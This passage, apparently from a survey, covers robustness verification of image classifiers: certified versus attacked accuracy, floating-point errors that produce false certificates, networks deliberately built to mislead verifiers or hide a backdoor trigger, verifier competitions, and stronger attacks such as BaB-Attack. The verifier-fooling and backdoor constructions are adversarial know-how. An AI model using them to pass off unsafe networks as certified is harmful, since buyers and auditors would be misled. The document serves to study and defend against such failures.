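These networks are still far smaller than the most robust classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks at 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, while Zhou, Brix and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million for networks in the same benchmark families. The CIFAR-10 classifiers with the highest attacked accuracies include wide residual networks with more than 200 million parameters, which is more than 50 times the largest network by the first count and more than six times by the second. Researchers also usually attack those classifiers at a radius of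 8/255, four times the radius for the CIFAR-10 networks in Dathathri and colleagues' set. Even on the competition networks, CPLEX could not solve the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

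## When a certificate or a counterexample is itself wrong

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable input. Attacked accuracy is an upper bound only if the adversarial examples are real. A loose verifier widens the gap between the two bounds but leaves both valid. If the verifier is unsound, true robust accuracy can fall below certified accuracy.

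A false certificate does more harm when certified accuracy is close to true robust accuracy. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the verifier certified 450 and left another 120 robust inputs undecided. If ten of those certificates were false, true robust accuracy would be 56% instead of 57%, still far above the certified 45%. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, however, BICCOS certified all 153 images that PGD had failed to break, so a single false certificate would make the reported 76.5% too high.

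### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. In double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, the first addition rounds back to 10^20 and the answer is 0, whereas subtracting before adding 2020 gives 2020.

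Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two places:

1. The verifier computes its lower bound L in floating point, so L may be slightly higher than the real-number network's worst-case margin. Call the largest such error η.
2. The deployed network also rounds, so its margin may be slightly lower than the real-number one. Call the largest such error δ. It depends on the precision and on the order in which the hardware and software add things up.

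The certificate holds for the deployed network only if L is greater than η + δ, but a verifier that ignores rounding error checks only that L is greater than zero.

### Images with almost no margin

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates on trained networks. They trained one small network for MNIST at radius 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using PGD and Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty. For each dataset they took 32 test images that Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier had certified, and treated each image as follows:

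1. Darken the image by multiplying every pixel by a constant, and search for the constant at which the verifier's answer changes. The result is an image that only just passes, with a worst-case margin close to zero.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set where the margin is almost at its minimum.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 per pixel, and keep those that lower the margin in the deployed network. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

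They did this for five ways of computing a convolution in the software library PyTorch, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, a fast method for graphics processors, has larger rounding errors than the others and accounted for 32 of the 82. The search succeeded whenever the margin at the end of step 2 was below 8.3 × 10^−7, and the largest margin at which it succeeded was 3.2 × 10^−4.

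None of these failures involved an unaltered test image. CROWN, a much looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Its bounds fall short of the true margin by far more than the rounding error, so it certifies an image only when the true margin is much larger than that error. An exact verifier does not have this protection because its bounds match the true margin.

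### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Someone who designs the network can make the rounding error as large as they like. Zombori and colleagues built a small network with one input between 0 and 1 and a neuron whose largest value is

ω − ω + 1

where ω is more than 2^53. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which puts some inputs in the other class. A solver that adds 1 to ω first loses it and gets 0, so every input appears to belong to the same class.

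In every test, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier wrongly reported that no adversarial example existed for this network. The tests covered three solvers, 500 settings of another weight and 17 values of ω.

Weights of 2^54 are easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, which requires an average weight of only about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. At ω = 2^54, more than 90% of these disguised networks misled the verifier with all three solvers, and at larger values all of them did. The same method can hide a backdoor in an ordinary classifier. For MNIST, the trigger was a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, which never occurs in the dataset. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks exist.

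Incomplete verifiers are vulnerable too. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron is just barely off throughout the perturbation set and the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by 10^−7. CROWN certified the network, but random changes to the input then produced adversarial examples in all five implementations. Requiring a minimum margin would not protect against a hostile designer, who could multiply the final scores by 10^7 to make the margin look normal, which would enlarge the rounding error by the same factor.

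Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not be enough either. Suppose a network classifies correctly only while ω − ω + 1 equals 1, where ω is so large that floating-point arithmetic rounds ω + 1 to ω. An exact verifier would correctly certify the real-number network, but a deployment that adds the 1 to ω first would compute 0 and misclassify. A certificate for deployed use must therefore specify how the network computes its sums.

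Some verifiers, including Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly, account for rounding error by keeping upper and lower limits on each result. Jia and Rinard point out that these limits are based on a plain sum of products and may not hold for faster methods such as Winograd. Alternatively, designers can restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of that product recovers the exact answer. Binarized networks are an extreme case of this approach.

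### Checking an adversarial example

An adversarial example is much easier to check than a certificate, but the check still has to be strict. Jia and Rinard required that every pixel lie between 0 and 1, that no pixel differ from the original by more than the radius, and that the implementation being tested misclassify the image. They tested the first two conditions in both single and double precision, because a pixel exactly at the limit in one can be slightly outside it in the other.

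A counterexample saved as an ordinary image file must also stay within the perturbation set and be misclassified after rounding, because these files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. At radii of 2/255 and 8/255, rounding to the nearest stored value cannot take a pixel outside the set. The MNIST radius of 0.1 is 25.5 steps of 1/255, so a pixel at the limit can round to 26 steps, which is outside the set. Jia and Rinard's last random changes were about 1/20,000 of a step, so rounding would erase them.

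An example that fails only the rounding test still shows that the input is vulnerable under the usual definition, which allows any value between 0 and 1. However, an attacker couldn't save that image in an ordinary file. Certificates don't need this test, because a proof that covers all values also covers the ones a file can store.

A counterexample can also violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues found such cases in the 2025 verification competition, so they scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10^−6.

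*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tolerance enlarges the set of allowed violations, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool got its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's "safe" verdict.

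### Planted counterexamples and disagreements between tools

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs, which can produce false certificates, as rounding can. These bugs are hard to detect on ordinary benchmarks. If attacks fail on an input, nobody knows whether a certificate for it is false. If an attack succeeds easily, most verifiers find the adversarial example before they start on a proof, so the proof code goes untested.

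*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. It trains the networks to misclassify chosen points but stay correct and robust on most other inputs, so that attacks will miss those points. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three established verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT). The competition uses a version of it, along with 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers.

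For most competition problems, the organisers rely on disagreement between tools to identify incorrect answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If one tool returns "safe" and another returns "violated", the second must supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the first tool receives the penalty. The table shows the number of incorrect results on the main track, including missing or invalid counterexamples.

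| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10^−6 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |

Many of these results are not false certificates. Agate's total is partly due to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox samples the input region and answers "safe" if its samples suggest no violation, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties in 2026, 86 came from a sentence-classification benchmark and eight from SoundnessBench, which was also the source of α,β-CROWN's only penalty. Vibecheck had no penalties and finished second overall, although its developers wrote it in two months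 with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The two columns for 2025 also show how often a problem was so borderline that the tolerance changed how a verdict was scored. Every error added by the tolerance was a "safe" verdict that the organisers had previously accepted. Excluding SobolBox, four tools lost 51 of their 4,129 "safe" verdicts, or 1.2%. Some of the 51 may have been correct proofs of the original property. The benchmarks also include controllers and power-grid models, so the percentage does not apply to image classifiers.

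A false "safe" verdict that nobody refutes still earns full points. One 2026 benchmark contains 200 CIFAR-10 problems for vision transformers at radius 1/255. Its designers had removed almost every image that PGD could break. ACT answered "safe" on all 200, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, did so on 123. If ACT is right, it has closed a gap of 38.5 percentage points on these problems. But it proved only 35 problems on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it received ten penalties elsewhere. Its 77 extra verdicts need independent confirmation before they can count towards a lower bound.

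### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers usually give no evidence for a "safe" verdict, whereas a "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample that anyone can run. A proof-producing verifier would also give a proof of safety. For branch-and-bound, the proof could list the cases and the inequalities that bound the margin in each one. A short, simple program could then check that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and that the inequalities establish those bounds.

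For the small network with c = 2.5, the proof would consist of the three cases that the earlier search closed and, for each case, the inequality bounding the sum of the two ReLUs by 2.

The checker does not rely on how the verifier found these cases, so a bug in the search cannot produce a false certificate that passes. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding in the verifier cannot produce one either. But such a proof covers only the real-number network, not rounding in the deployed one, unless the inequalities allow for it. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal, so the competition still relies on tools refuting each other's verdicts.

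### How far the accuracy figures could be wrong

On ordinary image classifiers, rounding probably changes measured accuracy by hundredths of a percentage point. If the worst-case margins of the certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 0.03% of them would be below 3.2 × 10^−4, the largest margin that Jia and Rinard's search overcame. Real margins are not spread evenly, but they would have to cluster very tightly around zero for rounding to change accuracy by a whole percentage point.

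Bugs have no such limit, because a faulty program can certify an input with a large negative margin. NeuralSAT received its eight penalties on only 60 SoundnessBench problems. α,β-CROWN did much better on that benchmark in 2026, with 45 valid counterexamples and one penalty. Most of the lower bounds for the seven networks in the previous section come from verifiers in the α,β-CROWN family. False certificates are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 16 to 32 points by which those verifiers narrowed the largest gaps, but they could still matter where the bounds differ by only one or two images.

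The estimate for rounding also assumes that nobody designed the network to exploit rounding. A buyer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier cannot assume this, and a high certified accuracy could be entirely false.

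## What can be inferred about undecided inputs

When attacks fail on an input and the verifier runs out of time, nobody knows whether the input is robust. A common argument says that true robust accuracy is nevertheless close to attacked accuracy:

1. On adversarially trained networks with exact answers, robust accuracy is close to attacked accuracy.
2. Better verifiers have narrowed the gap mainly by certifying more inputs, not by finding more adversarial examples.
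3. Larger adversarially trained networks resemble the ones in these tests.
4. So their robust accuracy is probably close to attacked accuracy too.

### Networks with known answers

How close attacked accuracy is to true robust accuracy depends on the attack. Accuracy under PGD was only 0.71 points too high on the adversarially trained MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues decided every input, but more than ten points too high on one of the MNIST networks that Xiao and colleagues trained for stability.

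In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used much heavier attacks on all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, then AutoAttack, and gave the surviving images to the α,β-CROWN verifier. Tjeng and colleagues had earlier used ordinary PGD on two of the eight, both CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, so the attacks can be compared directly on those two.

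| Radius | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under the heavier attacks | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.15% | 50.15% |
| 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.44% | 22.43% or 22.44% |

Accuracy under ordinary PGD exceeded true robust accuracy by 1.62 percentage points on one network and by at least 1.04 on the other. The heavier attacks missed no vulnerable image on the first network and at most one on the second, so attacked accuracy can be almost exact when the attack is strong enough. But certified training makes networks easier to attack as well as to verify, so this may not hold for adversarially trained networks.

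### Which vulnerable inputs PGD misses

Every input has a critical radius, the size of the smallest change that causes an error. An input is vulnerable if its critical radius is no larger than epsilon. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact critical radii for four MNIST networks with certified training. They sorted the vulnerable images into bins of width 0.01 and measured how often PGD with one random start succeeded in each bin.

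PGD nearly always succeeded on images with small critical radii, but its success rate fell sharply as the critical radius approached epsilon. The proposed explanation is that a run of PGD succeeds only if it starts in a basin of attraction, a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the clean image, these basins usually cover a large part of the perturbation set. If it lies just within epsilon, there may be few adversarial examples and few starting points that lead to them.

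Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks trained for different radii. At the same critical radius, PGD succeeded less often on the network trained for the larger radius. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside epsilon, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

More restarts help attacks find small basins, so these success rates understate what current attacks can do. The pattern still shows where to expect the remaining misses.

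### Why solved inputs are not a random sample

A verifier's lower bound underestimates the true worst-case margin, so the verifier is more likely to certify inputs with large margins. An attack is more likely to break inputs with very negative margins. The undecided inputs therefore disproportionately have margins close to zero, whether positive or negative.

Suppose that worst-case margins are spread evenly, the verifier's lower bound is always 1 too low, and the attack's upper bound is always 0.2 too high. The undecided inputs then have margins between −0.2 and 1, and one in six is vulnerable. If the verifier's bound were always only 0.1 too low, the undecided inputs would have margins between −0.2 and 0.1, and two in three would be vulnerable.

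Every input that the better verifier settled was robust, but most of the inputs it left undecided are vulnerable, so extrapolating from the settled inputs would be badly wrong. Attacked accuracy is equally far from the truth in both cases because its error depends only on the attack. The number of vulnerable inputs the attack missed is therefore a better guide than their share of the undecided inputs.

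A sound verifier cannot certify a vulnerable input, so if it has certified 109 inputs, the absence of vulnerable ones among them is not evidence about the others. Only a method that could have found an input to be either robust or vulnerable gives evidence about the rate of vulnerability.

One remedy is to draw undecided inputs at random and run a complete verifier on each one until it finishes. If all 60 inputs in a sample were robust, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the undecided inputs are vulnerable. Any run that doesn't finish weakens the conclusion, because that input might be vulnerable.

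A timeout does not suggest vulnerability by itself, either. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks that are robust by construction but designed to be hard to verify. One kind uses pairs of neurons with inputs

z1 = w·x + b1 and z2 = −w·x + b2

The inputs to the two neurons in each pair add up to b1 + b2. If that sum is positive, at least one neuron in each pair is always on, although both may be unstable. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the true class's score is the smallest of these values. That score is always positive and every rival scores zero, so the true class always wins. A verifier that treats the neurons separately allows both neurons in a pair to be off at once. Adding more pairs, however many, does not change the answer.

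### Whether certificates or attacks closed the gap

Certified accuracy has risen a long way towards attacked accuracy on the networks of Dathathri and colleagues. But comparisons such as the one by Zhou, Brix and colleagues change the verifier while keeping the same attacked accuracy for each network, so they cannot show how much a better attack would have lowered that upper bound.

Much of the earlier gap between attacked and certified accuracy has been shown to come from loose verification, and a recent result shows the same for the l2 norm. Chiu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv at an l2 radius of 32/255, where attacked accuracy is 63.5%. BICCOS certified 13.5% of images, while their own verifier, which combines a tighter form of SDP-CROWN with branch-and-bound, certified 49%. At least 35.5 points of the 50-point gap under BICCOS were therefore robust images. The other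 14.5 points remain undecided.

Another way to test the claim is to attack the undecided inputs with a method that doesn't fail for the same reasons as PGD.

### Attacks that search on and off states

Zhang and colleagues built such an attack, called BaB-Attack, from the parts of a branch-and-bound verifier. It searches through combinations of on and off neurons instead of following the gradient through pixel space. Within one combination the network is linear, so a linear program finds the worst image exactly.

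In the small network with c = 1.5, for example, PGD never moves if it starts in the left triangle. But if the search switches both neurons on, the margin becomes 1.5 − 2·x1, and the linear program immediately finds the adversarial examples at x1 = 1.

On real networks there are far too many combinations to try, so the attack has to guess where to look:

1. Run PGD from many starts and keep a pool of near misses, images that are still correctly classified but have very small margins.
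2. Split the problem on eight neurons at a time, which gives 256 cases for each case kept from the previous round.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin in every case. Discard the cases with positive bounds, since they contain no adversarial examples, and sample from the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds.
4. In a promising case, also fix the neurons whose state is the same in every near miss. Give the much smaller problem that remains to a MILP solver.
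5. In parallel, start from a near miss, free the neurons whose states differ within the pool, fix the others, and let the solver look for a lower margin nearby.
6. Add any better near misses to the pool and continue.

A verifier usually works on the case with the worst bound first, which builds a wide, shallow search tree. BaB-Attack searches deep into the tree quickly because adversarial examples appear at the bottom, where every neuron has a fixed state. It isn't guaranteed to cover every case, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that the input is robust.

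Zhang and colleagues ran it for up to one hour per image, and only on images that had survived all the heavier attacks and that α,β-CROWN could not certify. Networks C, D and E come from Dathathri and colleagues' set. Network F had normal training.

| Network and radius | Undecided images | Broken by BaB-Attack | Share broken | True robust accuracy now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST, 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 43% | 81.71% and 81.98% |
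| B, MNIST, 0.3 | 616 | 32 | 5% | 67.46% and 73.30% |
| C, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 2% | 47.48% and 48.96% |
| D, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 0.4% | 49.65% and 52.29% |
| E, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 914 | 6 | 0.7% | 44.35% and 53.43% |
| F, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,207 | 26 | 2% | 9.00% and 20.81% |

On C, D and E, the attack broke 10 of 1,330 undecided images and lowered the upper bounds by at most 0.06 points. This is the best available evidence that the heavier attacks had missed little on these networks. A general MILP solver with the same time limit broke seven.

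On network A, by contrast, at least 43% of the undecided images are vulnerable, as expected from the selection argument when a verifier has settled nearly everything else. But these 20 vulnerable images are only 0.2% of the test set, and robust accuracy on A is within half a point of the accuracy measured under the heavier attacks.

The low shares on the other networks are harder to interpret, because BaB-Attack may miss most of the vulnerable images. Its results depend strongly on how it searches. On network B, the search in steps 2 and 3 with the solver broke 6 images. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and using every component gave 32. The simplest version alone would have made the 616 images look much safer.

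### When more attacks stop helping

When more attacks or restarts stop lowering attacked accuracy, researchers often take this as a sign that it is close to true robust accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends on what they added. More restarts of one attack find the vulnerable inputs that are moderately hard for that attack but can miss the very hard ones.

Suppose that, among 100 vulnerable inputs, each restart of an attack succeeds with probability 1/10 on 60 of them and 1/100,000 on the other 40. After 50 restarts, the attack will have broken nearly all of the 60 and almost certainly none of the 40. The next 450 restarts will break only about 0.5 more inputs on average, so the curve of broken inputs against restarts looks flat even though about 40 vulnerable inputs remain. For a single input, 500 failed restarts show with 95% confidence only that the success probability per restart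 is below about 0.6%.

Different kinds of attack make a better test. Zhang and colleagues tried six more attacks on the undecided images, including longer runs of two parts of AutoAttack and a more compute-intensive version of the whole suite. On C, D and E, the six attacks broke none of the 1,330 images, so attacked accuracy had levelled off, but BaB-Attack still broke ten of them.

On the two MNIST networks, the six attacks together broke at most ten images, while BaB-Attack broke 52. Attacked accuracy had nearly levelled off there too, even though the six attacks had missed at least 42 vulnerable images. All six search pixel space, so they can miss the same images.

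Failed attacks also give some information, because the smallest margin they reach is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. On the images that no attack broke, BaB-Attack usually reached smaller margins than the other attacks. A bound that keeps falling towards zero is a reason to keep searching for an adversarial example, while one that stays well above zero under very different attacks makes robustness more likely.

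### Bracketing the critical radius

An attack or verifier run at one radius gives a yes or no answer at best. Running both at many radii gives a range for each input's critical radius. The largest radius the verifier certifies is a lower limit, and the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds is an upper limit. The input is undecided at any epsilon between them.

Attacks usually overestimate critical radii by much less than verifiers underestimate them, so an undecided input is more likely to be robust when epsilon is closer to the certified radius than to the radius found by attacks. On small, normally trained MNIST networks, the best certified l-infinity radius was less than half the true one, while the radii found by Marro and Lombardi's pooled attacks were about 4% too high on average.

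An MNIST image is undecided at epsilon = 0.1 if its certified radius is 0.086 and an attack succeeds only at 0.155, which are the average radii for one of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. Such an image is vulnerable only if the attack's radius is at least 55% too large, so it is very probably robust. If the attack had succeeded at 0.102, an error of 2% would be enough, and the image could easily be vulnerable.

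This requires an estimate of the attack's errors on the network in question, and those errors vary. In Croce and Hein's comparison with exact l2 distances, Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated the distance by an average of 2.7% on one small MNIST network and 6.9% on the other. L-BFGS, an older attack, overestimated it by 27% on the first and 1.8% on the second, so neither attack was better on both networks. On each network, both attacks overestimated the distance for their worst image by at least 34%.

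Exact critical radii can also provide test cases. For each rival class, Troxell and colleagues use MILP to find the smallest change to the input that raises the rival's score to the true class's. The smallest of these changes is the critical radius. They set epsilon just below it, so the input is known to be barely robust. Setting epsilon just above it would give an input known to be barely vulnerable. An attack's success rate on many barely vulnerable inputs would estimate how often it misses the cases that matter most, at least on networks small enough for the solver.

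### Random sampling and rare failures

Another approach is to classify random points in the perturbation set. If the network classifies all N independent points correctly, then with 95% confidence it fails on less than about 3/N of the set. More elaborate methods can estimate much smaller shares in stages. They find points with a fairly low margin, sample around those for points with a lower one, and multiply the estimated shares from each stage.

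All of these methods estimate how much of the perturbation set is adversarial, but robust accuracy depends on whether the set contains any adversarial points at all, because an attacker does not choose points at random.

In the small network with c = 1.9999, only one point in 40,000 is adversarial, so a test of 10,000 random points has a 78% chance of finding none. But PGD succeeds from every starting point outside the left triangle, because the gradient leads straight to the edge x1 = 1, so an ordinary attack would break the network on the first or second try.

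The problem grows with the number of pixels. If an adversarial example needs 100 particular pixels in the upper half of their permitted ranges, a random point meets that condition with probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30. A gradient-based attack can still find such a point easily.

Random sampling could replace a proof only if every vulnerable input had an adversarial region large enough to find by sampling. Suppose every point within epsilon/10 of the worst point, in every pixel value, were known to be adversarial. If the worst point is at a corner of the set of allowed perturbations, that region covers 1/20 of each pixel value's range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the region may fill only (1/20)^3072 of the set, and finding it at random would take about 10^3997 samples. Sampling estimates are useful when the changes are random, as with sensor noise, but they do not give a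 lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Larger networks and larger radii

The step from small networks to large ones is the weakest part of the argument. The CIFAR-10 networks C, D and E have two convolutional layers and were tested at a radius of 2/255. The classifiers with the highest attacked accuracies are far larger and are usually tested at 8/255. No exact results exist for networks like those.

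There are reasons to expect attacks to miss more adversarial examples on undecided inputs. PGD's success rate near epsilon was lower on networks trained for larger radii. Adversarial training also stops penalising a network once the training attack fails, so it can leave adversarial examples that are hard for that attack to find. On MNIST at radius 0.3, even the heavier attacks missed some adversarial examples.

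A larger radius does not always make attacks fail. On the CIFAR-10 residual network with certified training, the heavier attacks missed at most one image in 10,000 at 8/255. The effect of network size is unclear from networks A and B. B has four times as many channels in each convolutional layer and many more undecided images, but the attack is known to have missed 0.32% of the test set on B and 0.20% on A. The remaining 584 undecided images on B could completely change that comparison.

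For large adversarially trained networks, the argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. If several very different attacks agree, true robust accuracy is more likely to be a few points below attacked accuracy than tens of points below. Results on small networks do not justify estimating it to within a tenth of a point.

### Reporting an interval and a judgement

A report of robust accuracy should state what is proven separately from what is likely. The proven part is an interval from certified to attacked accuracy, along with the share of undecided inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification*, by Maleki and colleagues, also treats true robust accuracy as an interval, since nobody can observe which uncertified inputs are robust. According to Troxell and colleagues, the verification competition instead treats a problem as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample,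 even if some tools time out. That is a practical scoring rule, but applying it to a test set would mean assuming that true robust accuracy equals attacked accuracy.

For CNN-B-Adv at 2/255, Zhou, Brix and colleagues give bounds of 54.5% and 65.0% on 200 images. Of these, 109 are certified, 70 are misclassified after PGD and 21 are undecided. If a share v of the undecided images is vulnerable, then

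true robust accuracy = 65.0% − 10.5% · v

Two of the rates from BaB-Attack give very different values of v.

| Assumption about the 21 images | Expected number vulnerable | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as C, D and E combined (10 of 1,330) | 0.2 | 64.9% |
| Same rate as A (20 of 47) | 8.9 | 60.5% |

The rate from C, D and E is the closer match for CNN-B-Adv, because those networks come from the same set and share its dataset and radius. But it is probably too low, because it counts only the vulnerable images that BaB-Attack found. It was also measured on images that had already survived 500 restarts and AutoAttack, whereas the upper bound for CNN-B-Adv comes from PGD alone. If BaB-Attack found only one in ten of the vulnerable images, v would be 7.5% and robust accuracy would be 64.2%.

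The result could then read: "Robust accuracy on these 200 images is between 54.5% and 65.0%, with 10.5% undecided. We think it is probably between 60% and 65%, and more likely in the upper half of that range." Robust accuracy would be below 60% only if at least 11 of the 21 undecided images were vulnerable, a higher rate than on network A. At one hour per image, BaB-Attack could test all 21 in less than a day, and each successful attack would lower the upper bound by half a percentage point.

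## Why the record certified and attacked accuracies belong to different networks

Researchers often compare the highest attacked accuracy with the highest certified accuracy, although the two records come from different networks. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet. One network had 57.70% accuracy under attack at radius 4/255, while the best certified accuracy was 9.54%, at radius 1/255 and on downscaled images. Because the networks, radii and image sizes differ, the 48-point difference is not the share of inputs whose robustness is undecided.

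Let A be the network with the record attacked accuracy and C the network with the record certified accuracy. Then

attacked(A) − certified(C) = [attacked(A) − attacked(C)] + [attacked(C) − certified(C)]

The last bracket is the gap between attacked and certified accuracy for network C. Part of that gap is looseness in the verifier, and the rest is vulnerability that the attack did not find. The other bracket is the difference between two networks' attacked accuracies, so a better verifier cannot change it.

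### The gap within certified-trained networks

Training that mixes attacks with interval bounds produces the ReLU networks with the highest certified accuracies. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a training loss expressive if a single parameter α moves it continuously from pure adversarial training at α = 0 to pure interval training at α = 1. Their MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight 1 − α on the adversarial loss and α on the interval loss. Their CC-IBP applies the same weights to the margins and then computes the loss. For example, if an attack reaches a margin of 2 and the interval bound is −6, CC-IBP with α = 0.1 uses a margin of 1.2.

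Two newer methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to CC-IBP when the last hidden layer's outputs differ from the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT. It trains the network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image, and adds the interval loss.

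The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer convolutional design. The interval and MTL-IBP figures come from Mao and colleagues' benchmark. De Palma's figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are averages over six training runs.

| Training | Radius | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Gap within the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
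| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.52 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.17 |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
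| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |

At 8/255, attacked and certified accuracy are nearly equal. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.69% of images on the AD-CERT network. On downscaled ImageNet at 1/255, where clean accuracy is only 28.62%, CC-Dist has an attacked accuracy of 18.35% and a certified accuracy of 14.12%. That gap of about 4 points is far smaller than the 48-point gap between the two ImageNet records.

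At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, but the CC-Dist network may be more robust. True robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39% for AD-CERT and between 64.43% and 70.62% for CC-Dist, so the ranking is still open.

The ranking at 8/255 is also uncertain because CC-Dist's average certified accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in one experiment and 35.60% in another. Interval training, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% with later improvements and careful tuning, so newer methods have added about half a point of certified accuracy at this radius. They have also raised clean accuracy by five points or more.

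Both bounds are close to the true robust accuracy on these networks partly because few of their neurons switch between active and inactive when the input is perturbed, which helps both attacks and verifiers. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of these unstable neurons on MNIST by classifying 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image. At radius 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training.

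Most of the images that these networks fail on are vulnerable, and many are the same across networks. On MNIST at radius 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the networks trained with six certified training methods. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one such image would be expected. Each network had at most 78 undecided images, so each misclassifies at least 374 of the 452, either unmodified or under attack.

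### The records and the gap between them

RobustBench is a public ranking of networks by attacked accuracy. Its record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, held by a wide residual network trained with 300 million generated images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) still gave this as the record in October 2026. The table also includes the highest attacked accuracies for the seven-layer architecture, from Mao and colleagues at 8/255 and from Melis and colleagues at 2/255.

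| Adversarially trained network | Radius | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, the record | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 8/255 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 8/255 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Seven layers, EDAC | 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Seven layers, adversarial distillation | 2/255 | 88.64% | 73.62% |

Other attacks may still lower these figures. MeanSparse modifies a trained network to remove small variations from its neurons' outputs. The network with MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but an attack adapted to the method lowered it to 73.10%.

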